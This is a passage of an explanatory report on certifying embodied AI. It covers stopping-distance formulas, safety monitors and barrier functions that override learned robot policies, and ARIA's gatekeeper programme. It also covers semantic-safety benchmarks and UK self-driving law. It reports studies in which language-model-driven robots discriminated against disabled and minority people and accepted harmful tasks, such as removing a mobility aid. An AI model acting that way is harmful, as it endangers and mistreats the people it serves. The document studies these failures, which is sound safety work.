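The first three terms are the distances in the example: the person's movement, the robot's movement while reacting, and its movement while braking. The standard also uses a constant 1.6 metres per second for the person's speed. C is the distance a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

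These margins can be substantial. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C as 8(d − 14) millimetres for a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it. Here d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. If d is 40, C adds 208 millimetres, and the distance in the example rises to about 1.52 metres before any allowance for position errors.

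According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO moved the formula, previously only in a technical specification, into a normative annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, so makers and installers who claim to meet that standard have to take it into account. But ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) limits the original specification to industrial robots, although it suggests the principles may be useful elsewhere.

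The arithmetic is certain, but the numbers that go into it may be wrong. The distance changes quickly when they do:

| Situation | Person moves | Robot moves while reacting | Robot moves while braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.96 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 1.31 m |
| Braking takes 1.5 s | 2.56 m | 0.10 m | 0.75 m | 3.41 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.15 m |
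| Robot detects the person 0.5 s late | 1.76 m | 0.60 m | 0.25 m | 2.61 m |

If the designer assumes the robot can brake in 0.5 seconds, but it needs 1.5 seconds when loaded and on a slippery floor, it will still begin to respond 1.31 metres from the person. It will be travelling at about 0.7 metres per second when it reaches them. The proof is valid, but it doesn't protect the person because the assumed braking time is wrong.

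A humanoid's braking time is especially uncertain because the robot has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. It therefore presents its distance as a bound based on the worst measured stop, and does not call it certified. Software delays also increase the distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional-safety standards require the calculation to use worst-case computing times. In the example, every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 centimetres to the distance.

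### Overriding a learned model

It is hard to prove anything useful about a large learned model directly. A separate safety controller, like the one in Digit, can be much simpler and therefore easier to verify. One arrangement pairs a main controller, which may be learned, with a monitor and a backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which in the example means at 1.31 metres. Once engineers have proved that the monitor and backup work together, the proof holds whatever movement the learned model outputs.

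The backup also needs a safe action to take. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against simply switching off the controller of a moving car, and a balancing robot raises the same problem. Even a sensible fallback can be wrong in some situations. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still.

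A control barrier function makes the override gradual. Suppose a robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from someone who is standing still. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.5, so that the robot is safe while h is positive. The controller limits the robot's speed towards the person to αh, where α is a constant that sets how fast the robot may approach at a given distance. With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At 0.5 metres it must stop. Because h shrinks at a rate of at most αh, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its positive starting value and t is time. This bound never reaches zero, which proves that the robot stays more than 0.5 metres from the person.

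If the learned model outputs a speed within the limit, the controller passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest speed that the limit allows. For a whole arm, finding the closest allowed command is a small optimisation problem, which a computer solves repeatedly as the arm moves.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, their steps also reduce h, so the robot's speed limit falls to h − 1.6. At a distance of 1.5 metres the limit is −0.6, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If there is a shelf behind it, it has no permitted movement left and the proof fails. The separation formula is less strict because it only requires the robot to have stopped by the time the person reaches it.

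Real robots also can't change speed instantly. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for this by basing h on the smallest distance predicted during braking instead of the current distance. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and the margin C has to be large enough to cover any error.

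Researchers have begun to put such filters on robots run by large models. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one earlier filter that corrects a model's actions to prevent collisions, and another, by Brunke and colleagues, that enforces semantic constraints without changing the model. Once other software has translated "don't carry water over the laptop" into a forbidden region above the laptop, a barrier function can keep the cup out of that region, but the proof does not show that the translation is correct. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers moving hazards, and *VLPSA* (2026) covers the robot's whole body.

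A safety filter can push the robot into positions that were missing from its model's training data. The model may then perform poorly, or keep outputting the movement that the filter has just blocked. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied demonstrations for robots that will work with safety filters.

Some dangers, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are difficult to express as distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) therefore learns the barrier instead of deriving it from equations. In a test on a real robot, the unfiltered movements lifted and spilled the bag every time. With a simple switching filter, the robot lifted the bag the least but could also move very little along the table. The learned filter could evaluate thousands of possible movements in 10 milliseconds, which is encouraging for robots that have to react quickly. A version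 that ran each movement through the world model could not evaluate even 50 in that time. But the world model is itself learned and predicts features of camera images, so the method is closer to a well-tested filter than to a proof of safety.

### What ARIA set out to do

Proofs about braking are short because the model has only a few numbers. ARIA wants to make proofs about much larger systems practical. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. At first, ARIA hoped to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

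Universities lead most of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, including teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York and Birmingham. These teams are developing mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also funded six teams, from fields such as law, economics and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect society's values. Companies played a larger role in applications. The start-up HASH leads a project on medicine supply chains, for which it has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA had planned to give another £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

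In late 2025, ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without a dedicated team. He had also come to think that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

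ARIA then dropped a planned second funding call for applications in which software controls physical systems, although it let existing projects finish. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, gives priority to cybersecurity. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. "Robotics in human environments" is still on her list of possible applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

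Cybersecurity is a sensible choice for the programme, because a mathematical model can describe software far more exactly than it can describe a warehouse floor. HACMS, an American military research programme, set a precedent by using formally verified software components that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that proofs can keep intruders out of a machine's software, but it doesn't show that the machine will avoid a power line. The cancelled call is a loss for robotics, since it could have tested guarantees against physical equipment. ARIA funds research without vouching for any product, so an injured worker could not hold it to a promise.

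In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple himself says the science of AI reliability is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", and he suggests controlling and limiting the damage as the next best thing. He was speaking about advanced AI in general, but the small verified controller on a robot is a modest example of that approach.

### What the model leaves out

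Critics of this approach can argue that the physical world is too complicated to model. There may be oil on the floor, glass in front of the sensor, or a child on a scooter when the model includes only walking adults. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

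That formula is hard to satisfy for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for one shift is only about 75%. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.97%, but the proof still needs statistical evidence that ε is that small. Getting that evidence by observing the robot would take about 83,000 hours without a single error in the model, by the same reasoning that applies to failure-free operating records.

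The proof breaks a claim about safety into claims about braking, detection and computing time, so people need statistics on those rather than on injuries. Much of the safety claim can then be tested before anyone gets hurt. For example, a laboratory can make a robot perform hundreds of emergency stops in a week, with worn brakes, a full load and a wet floor, and measure every one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world it acts in must be one that can be modelled well enough for those plans to work. This may be a fair answer to someone worried about an AI seizing power, but it is a weak argument for today's embodied AI, because a robot can break someone's foot without being able to predict anything.

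Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down. Someone who declares a robot safe after a thousand successful runs is assuming that the next floor will resemble the test floor, and may never write this down. This is right, and a strong reason to publish the model along with the proof. But it leaves out one advantage of testing on a real floor, which is that any oil there affects the result even if nobody thought of it.

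A monitor can catch some errors during operation. Each time the robot brakes, the monitor can compare the actual stopping time with the predicted one and make the robot keep a greater distance if its brakes are getting worse. The monitor can't catch a failure to detect a person, because nothing in its data would look wrong.

Designers can also make the model more cautious, for instance by assuming that anyone nearby might run at the robot, but the robot then stands still for much of the day. A proof for a robot that has to hold someone would need limits on force and pressure instead of distance, and a model of both the person's body and the robot's.

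### Specifying what people want

Values are harder to specify than distances. Dalrymple and colleagues give household robots as one example of what the approach might achieve. Their specification lists cleaning, fetching things, adapting to people's needs and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but doesn't define harm. This is fine as a description of a research goal, but no verifier could use it yet.

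One shortcut is to measure something that usually goes along with what people want, such as how many care home residents are up by nine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the danger, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A robot that pursued this target efficiently might get a resident up when she had good reason to stay in bed. The robot could instead learn her preferences from her behaviour, but if she stays in bed, she may be tired, be in pain or dislike the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data cannot identify the underlying preferences uniquely, even in infinite amounts.

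They suggest several ways around this. Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part, so that "the car does not hit a pedestrian" needs no mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. They can also choose rules that are stricter than necessary but easy to state. AI might help by finding situations where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people can decide which they prefer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot and the person share a goal that only the person knows, which gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

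These are reasonable answers for physical safety and for rules about consent, such as asking before touching someone. But none of these methods determines whether a resident's wishes or her doctor's advice should take priority when they conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so other approaches share this difficulty. That is true, but someone still has to make that decision before verification can start.

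### Who writes, checks and reopens the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann likewise wants the people affected to have a say in specifications, and asks how to combine their preferences when they disagree. A public authority is the best candidate to set the limits that protect everyone, such as the greatest acceptable probability of a collision, because bystanders have no contract with the maker. Within those limits, the person using a care robot should be able to set her own rules. University researchers can translate the limits and rules into mathematics and publish examples of what each would permit, so that people who can't read the mathematics can still object to it.

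The company has to supply the world model, but it has an interest in assuming that the robot's brakes work well. An independent laboratory should therefore measure stopping times and detection rates on robots taken from the production line, including under conditions that the company didn't choose. The warehouse or care home also has to confirm that its floors, lighting and people match the model's assumptions.

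Ammann also notes that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. In practice, the laboratory would have to check that the robot runs the same software as the proof covers. She suggests that cryptographic methods might let a company demonstrate this without revealing its secrets. If an assumption later turns out to be false, the party that vouched for it should be liable, so the certificate should name who measured what.

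As with the evidence about Digit's safety controller, the proof can remain valid after an update to the learned model if the monitor, the backup and their sensors stay the same. It may no longer hold after an update to the detector, the addition of a new gripper that makes the robot heavier, or a change that slows the safety computer by a tenth of a second. The company will know about such changes first and may be tempted to call them minor, so the regulator should decide in advance which ones require a new check.

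Wear can make a proof about a robot out of date even if its software has not been updated. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A regulator could apply this to robots by letting the approval lapse after a year, or sooner if the monitor records a robot taking longer to stop than the proof assumed.

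## Testing whether a robot's choices fit human values

Nobody can yet write most human values as equations for a verifier to check. Researchers instead test a model by describing a situation, asking what a robot should do, and comparing the answer with what people think is right. Google DeepMind, which develops models for robots, has built a series of such tests. University researchers tested a robot's model and found that it would treat some people worse than others. None of this work could support a certificate yet, but a regulator could reuse parts of it.

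### Questions made from injury reports

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. ASIMOV covers about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, too many to write by hand. The researchers started with images of real places and hospital reports of injuries, then used text and image generators to turn these into situations where a robot might do harm.

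Injury reports are a good starting point because they include accidents too odd for a designer to think of. But they only cover harm that sent somebody to hospital, so they leave out cases where a robot ignores people's wishes without injuring them.

People voted on the correct answers. A model's score, which Sermanet and colleagues call its alignment rate, is the share of questions on which its answer matches the one chosen by vote.

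The researchers also tested whether written rules improve the score. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives along with the question. Models drafted these rules from real-world data, and an automatic process then made them less rigid. For instance, the rule "never hand anyone a knife" would prevent a robot from helping a cook, so the amended rule might allow it when an adult is preparing food.

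Without any rules, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human votes 83.6% of the time, presumably because it had learned from text written by people. The top-ranked constitution raised agreement to 87.7%, removing a quarter of the disagreements. The headline figure of 84.3% is lower because it averages the 87.7% score under normal conditions with the score in an "adversary" mode, which must have been about 81%.

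A constitution may be more useful for accountability than for the four extra points. A care home manager can't read a model's weights, but she can read a rule about knives and object to it. However, the model can still misapply or ignore the rule, because a constitution only influences what the model decides, whereas a control barrier function overrides a forbidden movement.

### From one question to a score

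One example in the ASIMOV research involves a robot chef and a lit stove. Suppose five people vote on whether the robot should leave the kitchen to answer the door while the burner is on. Four say no, so "no" becomes the correct answer. The model scores one point if it also answers no, and nothing if it answers that a short absence is fine, although one of the five voters would agree. A rule against leaving a flame unattended might change that answer to no and so raise the model's score.

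The final percentage is the average over all such questions. It can't be converted into a failure rate at work, because researchers choose situations that are more likely to cause trouble than most of those a robot meets on the job.

Suppose the model answers correctly and the robot decides to turn off the stove before it goes to the door. It still has to find the knob, turn it the right way and keep its arm and any nearby cloth out of the flame. The question tested none of these skills. If a robot chose well in 87.7% of situations and then moved safely in 90% of those, it would get through only 79% of all situations without a mistake.

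*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models in simulation for mistakes in the movement itself. It identifies runs in which the robot completes its task but breaks a safety limit on the way. In one run, the contact force jumps above its limit and drops back within a single control step, which a person watching the video could easily miss. In another, the robot pushes aside an object unrelated to the task, and the object stays out of place until the end.

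The benchmark measures each limit with a number called robustness, which is positive while the robot keeps to the limit and negative when it doesn't. Dividing by the size of the limit makes different limits comparable. If the limit is 20 newtons and the robot presses with 25, the result is (20 − 25) / 20 = −0.25. Plotting this number over time shows when the robot broke the limit and by how much. A grader who checked only whether the robot had finished the job would record a completed run as a success even if the robot had broken the limit.

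A test of movement can also make a robot look more careful than it is. Suppose a robot carries out only 20% of dangerous instructions. It may have recognised the danger in the other 80%, or it may have dropped things. *HazardArena* (2026) separates these explanations by pairing each unsafe scene with a safe twin that has the same layout and needs the same movements. If the robot also completes only 20% of the safe twins, it is clumsy and has shown no judgement. If it completes 90% of them, it was probably refusing the dangerous instructions. This design is better than counting refusals alone, and a certifier could use the same idea with real robots.

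*HazardArena* also tests two remedies: a separate vision-language model that checks for danger while the robot works, and extra training on examples of refusing. A certificate would have to state which of these the robot used, since removing the separate checker could change the result even if the main model stayed the same.

### Newer tests and newer models

Google DeepMind has since revised its benchmark twice. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the first revision, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds videos and tests whether a model respects a particular robot's physical limits, such as what its gripper can hold. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that Google's video generator, Veo, produced the videos. Using generated videos avoids filming real accidents, but a model could do well on them and still miss something in footage from a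 scratched camera.

Of the 287 videos, 94 contain a realistic injury and 193 do not, although some of those 193 look alarming. A model that always predicted no injury would be correct for about 67% of the videos, so a regulator would need separate figures for missed injuries and false alarms rather than a single percentage. Even a model that caught all 94 injuries could have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, by the same reasoning that gave an upper bound for Digit's failures.

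The part on physical limits has 164 prompts, of which 37 concern the gripper and only five concern coordination between several arms. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. If the figure is right, a robot relying on one of these models would have needed something else to stop it from lifting what it couldn't hold. But the models date from 2025, and *ARC* reports the result second-hand while promoting its own certification scheme.

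Later models have done better, at least by Google's account. In April 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that reasons about a robot's surroundings. TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* reports that it beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by six to ten percentage points on safety tests that included identifying hazards from injury reports. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the model's successor made "significant gains" in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the new model is meant to stop the robot when somebody comes close and let it resume when the area is clear.

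With the same July 2026 release, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a reasoning model handles uncertainty and works with the other parts of a robot's software. The Next Web explains that the reasoning model has to refuse unsafe commands from the model that controls movement, point out impossible tasks and ask a person for help when necessary. These tasks are closer to a robot's work in a ward than answering a question about a photograph is.

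*ARC* calls the new benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model and doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The criticism is fair, even though it comes from a rival scheme. Google doesn't claim the benchmark is sufficient, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic safety as one imperfect layer alongside physical and operational safeguards.

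### Would the robot treat people equally?

A robot could recognise every hazard and still treat some people worse than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using language models without a robot. The researchers work at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham.

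The researchers selected the robot's actions the same way as SayCan, an existing planning method. The model receives an unfinished sentence and a fixed list of endings, and software calculates the probability the model assigns to each ending. The robot then acts on the most probable one. In one test, a factory robot has to predict whether its trust in a person should be low, medium or high. The researchers inserted "blind", "German", "elderly" and dozens of other descriptions into the sentence and compared the results. When the robot had to choose between two people, they ran the sentence in both orders and averaged the probabilities, in case being listed first made a person more likely to be chosen.

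GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it favoured non-disabled people over disabled people by an average of 67 percentage points, although many disabled people cook. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, favoured disabled people for the same task by 35 points. It also chose a sad face for a robot meeting an old person.

Small changes in wording changed the models' predictions. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" occupant but not for a "Romani" one, although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. Combinations of race and disability also affected predictions. Mistral 7B put the probability of a dirty room at about 0.5 for a Black autistic man and about 0.2 for a white autistic man. A fairness test that covered race and disability separately could miss this difference.

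The study also measured how evenly the models spread their harmful answers across the groups tested. Suppose a model rates somebody a high security risk. The uniformity is 100% if that person is equally likely to belong to any of the groups, and close to zero if they are certain to belong to one particular group. Uniformity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Mistral 7B scored at least 61% on every task, while GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several.

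Mistral 7B looks fairer than GPT-3.5 when measured by how uniformly it rates different groups, but its average probability of rating somebody a high risk was about 0.4. For GPT-3.5 the probability was about zero, with a few exceptions such as Iraqis, at about 0.5. A model that rated everybody a high risk would get a perfect score for uniformity. A regulator would have to limit both the number of harmful answers and their concentration on particular groups, and decide which matters more when a change to the model improves one and worsens the other.

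One weakness of these tests is that the model had to choose from the list, so it couldn't answer that a person's nationality is irrelevant to security. But a real robot with this type of planner couldn't either. The problem may lie partly in the planner's design, and a maker could fix that part by adding "ask" or "don't know" to the list.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave four chatbots a list of tasks and asked how feasible each one was. In one version, they also asked whether each task was acceptable. CoPilot accepted one harmful task, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without asking permission, which may leave that person unable to go anywhere.

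Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe if it fails a single item, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. This standard is reasonable for a task like taking away somebody's wheelchair. They also fail a model for rating a harmful task feasible, which is harsher, because a model can truthfully say that a task is feasible without approving of it. Even so, all four models failed on their acceptability ratings alone.

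The discrimination tests used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and the chatbots date from December 2023. These models are now old, so the results don't show how often a robot sold in 2026 would discriminate. The researchers also ran each chatbot only once per version of the prompt, which is enough to find a failure but not to measure how often it happens. The test sentences are still useful, and another laboratory could run them on a current model in an afternoon. Better scores for recognising hazards don't make these tests unnecessary, because a model can learn to identify a hot stove without becoming fairer.

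Unfairness can also make a robot's physical safeguards less effective. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which software for detecting people more often missed children, women and people with darker skin. A safe stopping distance protects only the people the robot detects. A robot that detects 99% of people on average could still have a much lower detection rate for children, so a regulator should ask for the rate in each group.

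### Whose answer counts as correct

Five people rated each video in ASIMOV-2.0, and Jindal and colleagues set the consensus threshold at 60%, or three of the five raters. This threshold excludes nothing on a yes-or-no question, because at least three of the five answers will always match. It is useful only when raters have more than two options, such as degrees of severity.

If 80% of the public would consider a situation dangerous, the majority of a random panel of five will disagree with them about 6% of the time, which is tolerable. If only 55% would, that rises to 41%, and the "correct" answer depends largely on who was picked for the panel. A bigger panel would identify the public's majority view more reliably, but 45% of people would still disagree with it.

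Google's tests are most reliable on injuries, where people mostly agree and a small panel is least likely to mislead. A good score on injuries is weak evidence that a robot's other choices fit human values.

University researchers also make contestable choices. Azeem and colleagues listed the practical joke of rearranging the keys on somebody's keyboard as an acceptable task, but admitted that some people would find it distasteful and that repeated jokes could become harassment. In their test of a rescue robot, both models tended to give low priority to groups such as white and able-bodied people. The researchers regard this as mostly positive, because disasters tend to hit other groups harder. Many people would object to any rescue robot that considered race at all. A certificate based on either view would endorse values that a large part of the public thinks are wrong.

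Sermanet and colleagues raise the idea of democratic alignment. Written constitutions would suit it, because people without technical training can debate a written rule. But if the whole population voted, the majority could outvote the people whom the robot touches. For a care robot, residents and care workers should have a large say, and disabled people should help to write the questions about mobility aids. The regulator should publish how each group voted, so that no one mistakes a majority of healthy, middle-aged voters for a consensus.

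It could then keep as ordinary test items only the questions on which, say, at least 80% of every group agreed. On the others, the correct answer would be for the robot to ask the person concerned, or whoever decides for her. This wouldn't settle the disagreement, but a laboratory could test whether the robot asks, as ASIMOV-Agentic already does for some kinds of uncertainty. A government could also settle some questions itself and write the answers into requirements. China's standards committee takes this approach in its proposed ethics rules for humanoids.

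### What a certificate would need

Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI. To certify a robot's values, the certifier would have to keep its test questions hidden and replace them regularly. Once the questions are public, a company can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then partly measures memory.

Replacing test scenes needn't be expensive. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) introduces a language for automatically generating simulated scenes with random variations and explicit safety constraints, so a laboratory could produce new ones for each examination. People would still have to decide the correct answers where values are involved. If five raters spent one minute on each of 3,000 questions, they would need 250 hours in total, and paying for that time would cost little compared with developing a humanoid.

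The certifier would also have to control how it words its questions. When Azeem and colleagues asked chatbots only how difficult the tasks were, roughly a fifth of the outcomes were wrong. When they also asked whether each task was acceptable, this fell to about an eighth. Mentioning acceptability seems to have made the chatbots more careful. The certifier should therefore use the prompts that the robot's own software uses at work, because added questions about acceptability may make the robot more careful in the test than it would be at work.

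An average score is a poor pass mark because a robot could offset a serious failure, such as taking somebody's wheelchair, with high scores on other items, such as handling hot coffee. A stricter scheme would allow no failures on critical items and require a set percentage on the rest. By the calculation used for Digit's operating hours, a robot would have to pass about 300 critical items without a failure to show that its failure rate on such items is below 1%. Azeem and colleagues suggest validating robots for particular operational design domains when a model can't be shown to be safe in general. This would make a representative set of items easier to collect, but a robot certified to fold laundry in a care home would need a new examination before it could help people out of bed.

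A certificate would also go out of date quickly. Google went from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to version 2 in less than a year. Even an update meant to improve safety may affect other abilities. When Jindal and colleagues trained ER 1.5 to think about safety, its accuracy at pointing to the right spot in an image fell from about 73% to 70%. The drop was not statistically significant and may have been chance, but a robot that points to the wrong spot may also reach for it. The company should have to repeat the critical items after every change to the model, along with some of the movement tests on the actual robot.

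Independent graders are the hardest part to arrange. ASIMOV-2.0 comes almost entirely from Google DeepMind researchers, one of whom is also at Princeton, and Google makes the models whose improvement it reports. Google deserves credit for publishing tests that its own models can fail, but it chooses which results to announce.

Universities could do the testing instead, but they depend on the same companies for access. Azeem and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 partly because OpenAI's interface let them read the probability of each answer, which their discrimination test required. They could run Mistral 7B on their own computer because its makers had released it openly. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to developers through its own online service, so outside researchers can question the model but don't control it. Testing movement also requires a robot, and a laboratory that borrows one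 from the manufacturer may hesitate to publish a bad result if it hopes to borrow another.

Fairness can also be neglected when companies treat it as someone else's responsibility. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which developers of AI models and the firms that build applications each left fairness to the other. A robot maker that buys its model from Google could likewise leave fairness to Google. A regulator could prevent this by making the robot's maker responsible for the whole examination, including the parts that depend on a supplier's model.

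To get the certificate, the maker would have to lend the laboratory several robots and a fixed copy of the software, and give it access to the probabilities where the tests need them. A levy on all makers could pay for the testing, so that no laboratory depended on the company whose robot it was testing. The laboratory should also have the right to publish a failure without the maker's consent.

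## Authorising self-driving vehicles in Britain

No British law yet requires an outside examination of a robot's choices before the robot can be sold, but Parliament has gone much further for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister can authorise a vehicle to drive with nobody in charge of it. The company behind the vehicle is responsible for how it drives and must be truthful about its safety. Most of the Act had not come into force by November 2026, so the scheme has not yet been applied to a real collision.

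### The self-driving test

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it satisfies the self-driving test, meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. It travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

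The minister assesses a car for particular locations and circumstances, so it might pass for dry motorways and fail for country lanes in fog. Each authorisation must list the locations and circumstances it covers. This makes the operational design domain part of the authorisation, so the company cannot quietly widen it.

An authorisation also specifies whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", someone inside who can take over when the car signals. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge that person over the way it drives. This immunity ends once the car has signalled for a takeover and the time allowed has run out, but the car must still be able to cope safely if nobody responds. Other cars can drive without a user-in-charge, so their passengers could all be asleep.

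Authorisation comes on top of type approval, the technical check that any new model of car needs. A United Nations regulation, which should take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, would require manufacturers to present a safety case and show that their organisations manage safety well.

### A careful and competent driver

The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act gives this statement two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement, proposes the lowest standard that the first aim allows, which is that vehicles be as safe as such drivers.

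The draft has ten principles. Seven describe driving: obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, and interacting safely with other road users and with emergency services. The other three require vehicles to stay within their design limits, to suit the territory where they operate, and to improve safety for everyone without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. A car that detected adults well but children badly should fail this last requirement.

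An examiner can watch for most of these behaviours. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the type approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework to assess vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

A short drive is better evidence of how a person will drive elsewhere than of how a learned model will. Someone who drives safely past a school in Leeds will almost certainly do so in Bristol, but a model may fail there because the railings are a different colour. The Department for Transport therefore expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

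The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against one because small trials could not show whether a vehicle had met it. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. By the rule used earlier for Digit's operating hours, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 120 years. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates would take less time, but the Department notes that local collision records are unreliable in places and that risk varies between types of road.

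These are good reasons to authorise the first vehicles without setting a limit on collisions. They are weaker once large fleets are on the road, because without a limit a minister can always conclude that the fleet is doing well.

### Is the standard high enough?

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. They asked whether a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or merely safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

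Some respondents to a call for evidence in 2025 thought this standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. Companies objected that a higher standard was undefined, could not be measured and would depart from international rules. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, supports the draft and prefers behaviours to numerical targets. But the consultation produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either, so the objection about measurement applies to both standards. A better argument is that if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, a stricter standard that delays them will lead to more deaths.

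Public opinion gives ministers some reason to set a standard above "careful and competent". The research group DG Cities found that doing so could significantly increase support for the vehicles. In six workshops run for the Department for Transport, people gave the proposed standard moderate support, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving. The Department's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that the phrase is also the legal benchmark for human drivers, but many participants found it ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving exam, and others liked the idea.

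The most detailed evidence comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, the company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles. Careful drivers would have to avoid more than 82% of the average driver's injury-causing crashes to do better, so the figure is encouraging even against that stricter benchmark. But the draft principles require comparisons with unimpaired, law-abiding British drivers in similar places, and American figures alone cannot meet that requirement.

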